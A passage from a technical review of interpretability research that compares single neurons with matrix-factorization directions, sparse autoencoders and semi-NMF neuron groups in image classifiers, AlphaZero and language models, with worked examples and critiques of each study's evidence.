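| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best method that shows only important pixels | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the first task, which used a biased classifier, people who saw CRAFT's factors predicted the classifier's answers correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 56% to 66% for people without explanations. For the leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heat map of important pixels. For the foxes, no method helped, and people who saw CRAFT's factors did worse than people who saw no explanation. Factors can evidently make a network more predictable when its rule is simple enough to name, but these three results don't show how often that happens.

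Both ICE and CRAFT find factors for one class at a time, so a factor has meaning only within its class. The fur factor for "rabbit" is not matched to any factor for "red fox". With 25 factors for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a layer would have 25,000 directions, many of them presumably near copies. Fel and colleagues point out that having more directions than neurons may help with superposition. But separately fitted factors are hard to combine into one account of a network, a problem that *Visualizing Weights* had raised.

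### Ten thousand chess positions

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, mainly searched its network for concepts that people had already defined, such as king safety. That approach can miss anything else the network represents, so they also used NMF, which doesn't require predefined concepts.

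The network has 20 blocks, and each outputs an 8 × 8 × 256 array, with 256 activations for every square of the board. McGrath and colleagues stacked each block's activations from 10,000 positions into a matrix with 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They factorized each matrix into 36 factors, for a total of 720 across the 20 blocks. This replaced the 256 activations for each square with 36 strengths, one for each factor. Each block's channel factors form a 36 × 256 matrix that is the same for all positions.

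Factors are easy to display in chess because they can be drawn directly on the board, without feature visualization. The researchers drew each factor's strengths on 50 random positions and looked for a rule that explained which squares were shaded dark. This method assumes that the activations at a square concern that square, which the network's design encourages but does not guarantee.

Some factors had clear chess meanings. One in the first block marked squares that the player's pieces could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally towards the upper right. Each step of the network combines information from neighbouring squares, so working out a long diagonal move takes several blocks. A factor in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for judging exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the current player,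 and was dark on the square where the opponent had left a queen undefended.

Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the activations may no longer correspond to their squares, or that some factors may be too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier blocks. The last possibility would be a serious problem for any method that interprets a layer in isolation. The early factors were easier to interpret because they were close to the rules of chess, and factors near the output presumably depend on judgements that are much harder to see on a board.

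The evidence for the readable factors is also weaker than the evidence for the CoinRun agent's features. When the agent's designers removed one of those features, the agent ran into buzzsaws. McGrath and colleagues found that their interpretations of the factors held in most of the 50 positions, but they consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. They did not run such tests on the factors.

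The researchers also found neurons they could interpret in the first block by measuring which pieces tended to be on the board when a neuron fired at a given square. A few responded to pieces that move diagonally (bishops and queens). The diagonal-move factor may combine several such neurons, but the paper does not compare the two, so it does not show that factors were better than neurons.

### When a good reconstruction changes the answer

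All of these factorizations are optimized to reconstruct the activations, so, like the 2018 neuron groups, they favour large activations over ones that matter to the model's answer. Fel and colleagues therefore measure each factor's importance afterwards, which can reveal a useless factor but can't recover information the factorization missed.

Suppose two photographs have activations of (10, 1) and (10, 0) for grass and a dog collar, and the classifier uses only the collar activation to distinguish dogs from wolves. It gives the first photograph a 98% chance of being a dog and the second a 2% chance. The best factorization with a single factor rebuilds both photographs as roughly (10, 0.5). This loses only 0.25% of the squared activation, but the classifier now gives both photographs a 50% chance of being a dog.

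In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens in real networks. They selected photographs that ResNet-34 classified correctly, rebuilt the activations from the factors and ran the rest of the network on them. With CRAFT's factors, the network recognised only 40% of the photographs of trains. In other classes, the top answer stayed the same but the probabilities changed considerably.

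Their method, FACE, adds the classifier's predictions to the objective:

$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - WH \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(A)\,\Vert\, p(WH)\bigr)$$

Here p(A) holds the class probabilities for the real activations and p(WH) those for the rebuilt ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. λ sets how much weight the objective gives to the predictions. The simple multiplicative updates no longer work with this objective, so FACE takes small steps down the gradient and replaces any negative entry with zero.

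On ten ImageNet classes, the method that reconstructed the activations most accurately was the worst at preserving the network's predictions. The last column below shows how far accuracy falls as the most important factors are removed one after another. A higher number means the network relied more on the factors the method ranked first.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Effect of removing factors |
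|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

FACE had only a slightly lower KL divergence than CRAFT here, but the gap was much larger on a second network, MobileNetV2, where FACE had 0.221 and CRAFT 0.400. Bhusal and colleagues also prove that a small divergence limits how much the probabilities can change. At 0.22, however, the limit still allows about a third of the probability to move to other classes on average, so the guarantee is weak at the values they obtained on ImageNet. Raising λ does not always help, because very large values made the factors less faithful on ImageNet and even reduced accuracy.

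Matching the predictions doesn't ensure that each factor contains only what the classifier uses. In the collar example, the best single factor that preserves both predictions is (10, 1), with a strength of 1 in the first photograph and 0 in the second. It rebuilds the first photograph exactly and the second as all zeros. The classifier's predictions don't change, but a picture of the factor would show mostly grass. The evidence supports the claim that the factors in *FACE* together contain what the network needs. This is weaker than the paper's claim that they reveal what a network "actually relies on", for instance facial features instead of hair in people with grey hair.

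The paper includes no human study, and Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that the added term may affect how understandable the factors are. The term could well make them harder to understand, since a network can use features that people have no names for.

### Does a shared factor keep its meaning?

Lost predictions looked less common in a larger comparison, at least for top answers. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ran the same methods on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34. The network kept its top answer for 99.7% of photographs with ICE's factors, 97.6% with CRAFT's and 99.8% with FACE's. The methods still differed in the effect of removing factors, with scores of 0.545, 0.808 and 0.939 respectively.

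Akash and colleagues also question the main advantage of shared factors. In photographs of electric guitars, FACE's leading factor highlighted a different part of the guitar each time. The direction was the same in every photograph, but it did not seem to stand for one thing, so a shared factor can have the same fault as a polysemantic neuron. The researchers give few examples, although they fixed the rule for choosing them in advance.

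Akash and colleagues choose the factors' names first. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "maple neck" for the guitar, and CLIP, a network that compares images with text, scores how well each phrase fits each part of each photograph. The method uses these scores as the heat maps and learns only the channel factors. When it learned the heat maps as well, which is ordinary NMF, the score for removing factors fell from 0.902 to 0.507, so choosing the names first changes which factors the method finds. The named factors still scored below FACE's 0.939, and a feature that the language model did not propose has no factor of its own. For a new photograph, the method estimates the heat maps from the channel factors, without CLIP, so the heat map for "maple neck" may not fall on the neck.

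*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that many methods of this kind do not reliably recover a unique set of features, and that researchers need methods that guarantee uniqueness.

Researchers can also build a new classifier on the factors, which avoids the question of what the original classifier uses. Zhang and colleagues suggested discarding the end of the network and classifying from the rebuilt activations, which lowers accuracy by 2% to 5% with 30 or more factors. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) trains a new classifier on a graph whose nodes are fixed NMF factors. The factors are then part of the computation by design, but the explanation applies to the new classifier, not the original network.

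## Neurons compared with other directions in image classifiers

Most studies of shared factors compared one factorization with another and did not test whether a factor is easier to understand than the neurons it replaces. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* relied on its authors' judgement for that comparison. Later experiments measured the difference, first for principal components and then for NMF factors. Sparse autoencoders have also revealed features of InceptionV1 that researchers missed when they studied its neurons one at a time.

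### Principal components and neurons in AlexNet

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, with the principal components of its activations. They argue that a good explanation should be interpretable, so that people can understand it, and complete, so that it accurately reflects what the network does.

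They measured completeness in two ways. One is the share of a layer's variance that the top k directions explain:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{Var}(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}(a_j)}$$

Here aᵢ is the activation along direction i, d is the number of directions, and the directions are ordered from highest variance to lowest. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance. Explaining the same share takes 2,782 neurons, about two thirds of the layer.

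The top principal components would explain more variance than the same number of neurons in any network, because PCA picks the directions with the most variance. Only the size of the gap is informative, and the measure exaggerates it. Suppose a layer has two neurons with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The first principal component explains 95% of the variance, and each neuron explains 50%. But one neuron's activation also predicts 81% of the other's variance, so it can account for about 90% of the total. The result for AlexNet does show that its neurons vary together strongly and that no small set of them dominates.

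The other measure is how quickly ImageNet accuracy falls as one removes directions from a layer, starting with the highest-variance ones. In most layers, removing principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. PCA doesn't guarantee this result, since a network's accuracy could depend little on the directions in which its activations vary most. But the comparison is uneven, because removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer removes 80% of its variance, while removing 42 neurons probably removes a few percent. Removing equal amounts of variance would be a fairer test of which directions the network relies on.

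To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues chose points along each direction, from its lowest observed value to its highest, and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. They showed 22 participants two copies of the resulting row, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

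This task tests whether a direction produces a visible gradual change, not whether it has a single meaning. A component that runs from dogs at one end to cars at the other could pass easily. The choice of patches may also have put neurons at a disadvantage. Changing one neuron out of 4,096 hardly moves the target point, so the other 4,095 largely determine which patches are closest to it.

Principal components did much worse than NMF factors in the study by Zhang and colleagues. This is compatible with the AlexNet result, because principal components can improve on AlexNet's neurons and still be harder to read than NMF factors. For someone who can look at only a few dozen directions, the AlexNet study is good evidence against choosing the most variable neurons, but weaker evidence for choosing principal components instead.

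### How far the result carries over to InceptionV1

Two of the three AlexNet layers with the largest differences are fully connected, and InceptionV1 has no fully connected hidden layers. The 2018 article also used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Dey and colleagues limit their recommendation to "networks like AlexNet".

*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), the first version of the study, examined InceptionV1. It used the activation atlas's method to sample a million activation vectors and looked for directions along which one visual property changes. It compared PCA and NMF with independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions that needn't be perpendicular and whose values are as statistically independent as possible.

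Dey and colleagues first tried the methods on an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors that differed only in frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark). ICA found all three properties, PCA missed angle, and NMF found none. They suggest that the non-negativity constraint may explain NMF's failure, but the way they visualized the factors probably contributed. Increasing the strength of one NMF factor alone makes the activation vector longer without changing its direction. They generated the pictures with an objective that depends only on the angle between vectors, so every point along the factor would produce much the same picture.

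In the first two layers of InceptionV1, ICA found all seven properties that the researchers expected, such as edge angle and the contrast between green and red. PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second. But the expected properties came from the Circuits articles, where researchers had already found them by sorting single neurons into families. The study shows that ICA can automatically recover what people had learned from neurons. It doesn't show that the components are easier to understand than neurons, and it doesn't cover the middle layers, where many neurons are polysemantic.

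### People's judgements of factors and neurons

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with NMF factors in experiments with 481 people. As in Borowski and colleagues' task, participants chose between two new photographs, using nine reference photographs that strongly activated a neuron or factor and nine that did not. The experiments tested 80 neurons in each of two networks, each paired with one factor.

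In the original version of this task, a person can often succeed without understanding the neuron. If one set shows fish and the other shows dogs, the person only has to pick the fish. So in two of the three experiments, the researchers looked for contrasting photographs from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes.

| Network and contrasting photographs | Neurons | NMF factors |
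|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any class | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, same or related classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, same or related classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Accuracy with factors rose with depth in both networks, while accuracy with neurons showed no significant trend. This fits the observation that polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. Factors affected the networks' outputs about as much as neurons did, and slightly more in VGG-16, so a lack of influence on the outputs does not explain why factors were clearer.

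However, the selection method gave the factors some advantage over the neurons. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 photographs that activated it most and factorized the layer's activations for them into ten factors. They kept the factor that was most often the strongest. For a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, this might be the cat factor, which would look more coherent than the neuron partly because it leaves out the cars. The result supports using a few factors to separate the things a neuron responds to. It doesn't show that one set of factors can replace all the neurons in a layer, which the researchers leave to future work.

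They also measured how close the factors are to single neurons. For a factor h in a layer of p neurons, the score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert h\rVert_1 / \lVert h\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖h‖₂ is the length of the vector. A single neuron scores 1, and equal weights on every neuron score 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a factor with equal weights on 100 neurons would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 would score 0.45. These factors are real combinations, unlike the nearly single-neuron factors of the CoinRun agent.

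ResNet-50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG-16 when people saw factors, but not when they saw neurons. Comparing networks by their neurons can therefore hide differences in interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units, which weakens their earlier finding that no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Some of those newer networks may have features as clear as InceptionV1's that do not correspond to single neurons.

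### From a few factors to thousands of directions

To cope with superposition, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns more directions than the layer has neurons and uses only a few of them for each activation vector. It has two parts. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation vector x:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

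The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the ReLU ensures that its activation fᵢ is never negative. Training adjusts the encoder weights Wₑ, the directions and the constants bₑ and b to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty on the activations. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term, halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the autoencoder's reconstruction.

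In the earlier example of a spaniel, a husky and a car stored in two neurons, describing the car as a spaniel plus a husky gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A separate direction for the car, (1, 1), rebuilds it equally well with a penalty of only 1 × 1.41 = 1.41, so training favors the separate direction.

NMF and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both rebuild activations from non-negative amounts of learned directions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model of the Earth's surface, uses NMF as a baseline to test whether non-negativity gives readable parts without sparsity or a large set of directions. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) points out that NMF usually has no built-in way to learn from data in batches, whereas SAEs do, which makes SAEs suitable for very large samples.

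Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layers mixed4a to mixed4e. These SAEs replace the sparsity penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the 32 largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The table compares the SAE for mixed4d with the neuron groups from the same layer for the photograph of a dog and a cat.

| | Neuron groups | Sparse autoencoder |
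|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors used for fitting | 196 | About a billion |
| Directions, for 528 neurons | 6 | 8,448 |
| Directions active at one position | At most 6 | 32 |
| Can directions have negative weights? | No | Yes |
| Finding the strengths for a new vector | Solve an optimization problem | Run the encoder once |

Negative weights let a direction represent the absence of something as well as its presence. Colin and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer NMF, because an SAE can learn a direction that no activation vector could have after a ReLU. In practice, a person can look through six factors in a minute but not 8,448 features in a day. The large dictionary therefore lacks the "human scale" that was a goal of the 2018 article, at least until someone selects the features relevant to a question.

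### Features that InceptionV1's neurons had hidden

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many directions as neurons. He trained them on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, sampling strong activations more often because most positions show background and produce weak ones.

In the clearest test, on the curve detectors of mixed3b, Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some SAE features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded most to orientations between those the neurons covered. The list of known detectors was therefore incomplete, even in the family that researchers had studied most carefully.

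Other features came from neurons with mixed responses. The Circuits articles could not classify neuron 44 in conv2d1. The SAE divided its activity among features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. Neuron 376 in mixed3b detects boundaries but responds more strongly when there is fur on one side, and the SAE appeared to separate a general boundary detector from one specific to fur.

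Neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, was a less tidy case. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a mistake and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. In these, the double feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. One would expect this if the two curves seldom appear together, since a feature for both would then have little use. The result also means that the features found depend on the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses.

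Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic comparison. To save computation, Gorton also used only one of the parallel sets of filters in each of mixed3a and mixed3b. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across several sets, so the original SAEs could not have captured them fully.

Bozoukov continued into the middle layers and used whole layers there because superposition seems more common. In mixed4b, features that draw mainly on the 5 × 5 filters responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as animals facing left. Those in mixed4d and mixed4e tended to respond to particular kinds of animal. Bozoukov also traced a path from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, to features for dogs' legs and fluffy white fur in mixed4d.

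Using an SAE addresses one of the objections in Circuits to factors found separately for each neuron or photograph, because every SAE feature belongs to one fixed set for its layer. The evidence is again selected examples, with no test of whether people find the features clearer than the neurons. According to Bozoukov, Gorton also found interpretable features in mixed5b, the layer whose neurons had seemed mostly meaningless in 2017. InceptionV1's neurons seem to explain less of the network than its reputation suggests, though nobody has measured how much less.

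Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should also check their interpretations with controlled experiments. Their method pairs each feature with both photographs that suggest its meaning and a direction researchers can manipulate to see what it does.

### Would another run find the same features?

A fixed set of features is useful only if it doesn't depend too much on chance. Several groups have found that training a sparse autoencoder again can produce different directions. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the network.

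*Archetypal SAE* tries to make the directions more stable by building them from averages of real activation vectors. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the method's apparent stability comes from how the training runs were initialized and measured. The runs started from the same directions, so their final directions could agree even if training had hardly moved them.

The measurement used the cosine of the angle between directions, which can make different directions look alike if they all lie close to the average activation. Suppose the average is (10, 10), and two runs learn the directions (10, 12) and (12, 10). Their cosine is 0.98. Subtracting the average gives (0, 2) and (2, 0), whose cosine is 0. *Ablating Archetypes* therefore treats this subtraction as necessary before comparing directions.

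The same problem may have inflated NMF's measured stability. Studies such as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which compared NMF, PCA and k-means on three networks, found NMF much more stable than PCA. But all NMF directions have non-negative weights, so the angle between any two is at most 90 degrees, and factors that resemble the average activation would match well for that reason alone. NMF may still be more stable, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

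### One curve feature or many?

The missing curve detectors also raise the question of how many there should be, because orientation varies continuously. If a layer represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle, eight evenly spaced directions leave every orientation within 22.5 degrees of a direction, and sixteen leave it within 11.25. More directions always fit better, so the number of curve features depends more on the size of the dictionary than on the network.

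Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, make this argument about InceptionV1. They group the learned directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. An active block can combine its directions in any amounts, including negative ones. The length of the resulting vector shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction within the block shows which version of the feature it is.

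A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation and reconstructed the whole circle. Three patterns accounted for 89% of its variation as a curve turned. The largest accounted for 59% and repeats once per full turn, so it distinguishes all orientations. The next accounted for 18% and repeats every 180 degrees, so it treats opposite orientations as the same. This may explain why some of InceptionV1's curve neurons also respond to opposite orientations. On this account, neurons and SAE features each cover part of the same continuous feature, with SAE features covering smaller parts.

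In a test on artificial data made by adding curved shapes together, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The data followed the method's assumptions, so the test shows that blocks work when those assumptions hold. It doesn't show that the assumptions hold in real networks.

The test on real activations used DINOv3, a recent vision model, and measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than those of SAEs at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested. Part of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to specify which directions are active. Choosing four of eight directions takes about 6.1 bits, while choosing two of four two-direction blocks activates the same number of directions and takes about 2.6. Even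 when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

A shorter description isn't necessarily easier to read. An SAE feature has one strength and one direction to visualize, while visualizing a block requires showing how it varies. *Structuring Sparsity* does this by choosing points inside a block and making a feature visualization for each. In one DINOv3 block, the images change gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. They resemble a path through an activation atlas, but cover a single block instead of a whole layer.

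## Neuron groups in language models

A text has a row of positions, as a photograph has a grid of them, so researchers can also look for neurons in a language model that fire at the same positions.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, known as the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. After each attention layer comes a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which handles every token separately. It reads a token's residual stream h, computes the activations of its neurons and adds the result back:

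$$a = \sigma(W_K h), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_V a = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here σ is an activation function, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ, a column of W_V, is what the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special, as in InceptionV1. But language models have many more neurons than InceptionV1. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 MLP layers, or nearly 459,000 in total.

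### From Ecco to sparse autoencoders

Ecco, a software library for inspecting transformers, was an early tool that applied neuron groups directly to text. Its documentation page *NMF* gives an example that reduces the more than 18,000 neurons of distilgpt2, a small language model, to 32 groups. Ecco displays the text with a small graph of each group's strength at every token, in place of the heat map. By default, the code puts the neurons from all layers into one matrix, so a group can span several layers, which was not possible with the 2018 groups.

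Distilgpt2's activation function, GELU, can output small negative values, which Ecco sets to zero before running NMF. This probably does little harm, since GELU never falls below about −0.17.

In 2023 much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders instead. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, split the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 learned features, on the view that the neurons were too polysemantic to study directly. Other researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, often on the residual stream or the output of an MLP layer rather than on its neurons. They also developed transcoders, which are trained to approximate an MLP layer with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Both methods learn their directions from scratch, so a feature need not correspond to any particular neurons.

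### Factorizing activations that can be negative

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) returned to neuron groups in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 2B and OpenAI's GPT-2 Small.

Ecco's shortcut would lose a lot of information in the two newer models. In these models, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the activation function. If that number is 3 and the other is −2, Llama's activation function turns the 3 into about 2.86, and the neuron's activation is about −5.7. The neuron then subtracts a large multiple of vᵢ from the residual stream. Ecco's shortcut would hide this subtraction by setting the activation to zero.

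Shafran and colleagues therefore use semi-non-negative matrix factorization (semi-NMF), which requires only one of the two factors to be non-negative:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of A is the activation vector for one token. Each column of Z is a neuron group, with a positive or negative weight for every neuron, and each row of Y gives one group's strength at every token. Z thus corresponds to the channel factors of an image and Y to its heat maps. Multiplying a group by W_V gives the direction it adds to the residual stream.

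The computer alternates between two updates. With Y fixed, the best Z is an ordinary least-squares solution, apart from a small constant λ that keeps the calculation stable:

$$Z \leftarrow A Y^{\top}\left(Y Y^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

With Z fixed, it rescales each entry of Y:

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^{\top}A]_+ + [Z^{\top}Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^{\top}A]_- + [Z^{\top}Z]_+\,Y}}$$

The multiplication ⊙, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. Both have zeros everywhere else. Nothing under the root can be negative, so Y stays non-negative.

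Suppose there is one group, (2, −1), and a token has activations of (4, −2), twice the group. The dot product of the activations and the group is 10, and the dot product of the group with itself is 5. From a starting strength of 1, the updates give √(10/5) ≈ 1.41, then 1.68, then 1.83, approaching the correct value of 2. For a token with activations of (−2, 1), the dot product with the group is −5, so the numerator is zero and the strength falls to zero. A group can contain negative weights, but its strength can't be negative, so the opposite pattern needs its own group.

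Allowing negative weights weakens the usual argument for why factorization finds parts, because one group can now add 3 to a neuron while another subtracts 3. It also means that semi-NMF by itself never has a unique solution when there are two or more groups. For example, if we subtract a tenth of group 1 from group 2 and raise group 1's strength at each token by a tenth of group 2's strength, the product stays the same and no strength becomes negative.

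Another constraint removes much of this freedom. During the factorization, the code keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each group by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, it keeps 5%. A group in Llama 3.1 8B therefore contains about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons, and one in Gemma 2 2B about 92 of 9,216. A mixture of two groups would usually need more neurons than that.

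The researchers fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 groups per layer to only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The groups therefore cover more than those from a single photograph, but much less than everything the layer can represent. The method has not been tested with thousands of groups.

### Do the groups match concepts?

For each group, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the tokens where the group was strongest, with some of the surrounding text, and asked what the tokens had in common. The common features it described included the word "resonate", the idea of implementing or establishing something, and historical documentation. GPT-4o-mini then wrote five new sentences that fitted each description and five neutral ones.

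The researchers scored each sentence by the highest cosine between the group and any token's activation vector. A group's detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of its average sentence score on the fitting sentences to its average on the neutral ones. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.15, the detection score is log 2, or about 0.69.

More than 75% of the groups had a positive score. This is weak evidence, since averages of 0.31 and 0.30 would also give a positive score, and a group unrelated to its description would get one about half the time. The comparison with other methods is more informative. The groups did about as well as, or somewhat better than, features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of sparse autoencoders. They also did better than autoencoders that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences. Using more groups usually raised the scores, but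 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B it lowered them, perhaps because the layer had fewer meaningful concepts to find in that text.

### Steering what the model writes

Detecting when a group is active does not show whether it affects the model's output. To test this, the researchers gave the model the opening "I think that" and amplified one group while the model continued the sentence. They tested both the group and its reverse at seven strengths and generated eight continuations for each setting, or 112 per group.

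GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 both for how well they expressed the concept and for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low. For example, a concept rating of 2 and a fluency rating of 0.5 give 0.8, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25. Only the best setting for each group counted. On 50 examples, GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed well with people's (rank correlation 0.8).

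The main competing method was difference-in-means, a supervised method that averages a layer's output over 72 sentences that express the concept and subtracts the average over 72 that don't. Semi-NMF, with 100 groups per layer, scored higher than the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Early layers were harder to steer with any method, because changes there carry through the rest of the network and tend to damage fluency.

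Matrix factorization outperformed the autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues trained themselves, but this is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. Theirs had only 100 features each, and they acknowledge that the small size and small data set made training unstable. With weak sparsity penalties, too many features were active at once, and with strong ones, many were never active. The researchers trained 252 autoencoders and compared 2,520 saved versions to find usable ones. The public autoencoders don't have this problem, but 100 of their features chosen at random may include many that are too obscure to describe or steer with.

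In later layers, the description of each direction came from the words it most promotes or suppresses, so a high score there partly confirms that amplifying a direction produces words it was already known to promote. This applied to every method, so it doesn't explain semi-NMF's lead. A bigger gap is that the test did not include single neurons, which the groups are supposed to improve on. It therefore can't show that a group of 143 neurons steers better than its strongest neuron.

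### What the days of the week share

Groups for related concepts overlapped. In GPT-2 Small, Shafran and colleagues factorized activations for sentences about units of time, then repeatedly factorized the resulting groups into fewer, broader ones. Groups for particular days merged into groups for the weekend or the middle of the week, and then into a group for days in general.

They also counted how many of each group's strongest neurons appeared in other groups. All seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days, and none of the days overlapped much with unrelated groups.

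To find out what these neurons do, the researchers amplified the core neurons in GPT-2 Large and then the neurons exclusive to each day. The table shows how the logits for the names of the days changed.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
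| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

The core neurons promote every day of the week, and the exclusive neurons single out one day, partly by suppressing the others. Tuesday's neurons do this almost entirely by suppression. The separation isn't perfect, since Thursday's neurons also slightly promote Wednesday, and Saturday's promote Sunday.

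This is the best evidence in the study that combinations matter, because the same neurons contribute to several concepts and have the expected effect when amplified. It doesn't settle what the groups should be, since eight groups, one for the shared core and one for each day's exclusive neurons, would rebuild the activations just as well as seven overlapping groups. The method can describe the core as its own group or as part of the seven others, depending partly on the number of groups.

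The researchers also tested hierarchies on 873 sentences about things and their parts, such as cars and tires. They measured what share of the words that the narrow groups promoted most were also among the 50 words that the broad group above them promoted most. The share averaged 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and 37% in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 5% and 0% when they paired broad groups with random narrow ones. They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the model and isn't a product of the method. But the method rebuilds each narrow group from the broad ones, so linked groups should resemble each other somewhat anyway, and random pairs don't control for that.

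### Circuits of single neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab, and Stanford University reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a small number of individual neurons can account for how a model performs a simple grammatical task. This result seems to conflict with the work described above.

The task is to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked the neurons by their attribution to the difference between the two verbs' logits and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. They then replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages and measured how much of the preference survived:

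$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

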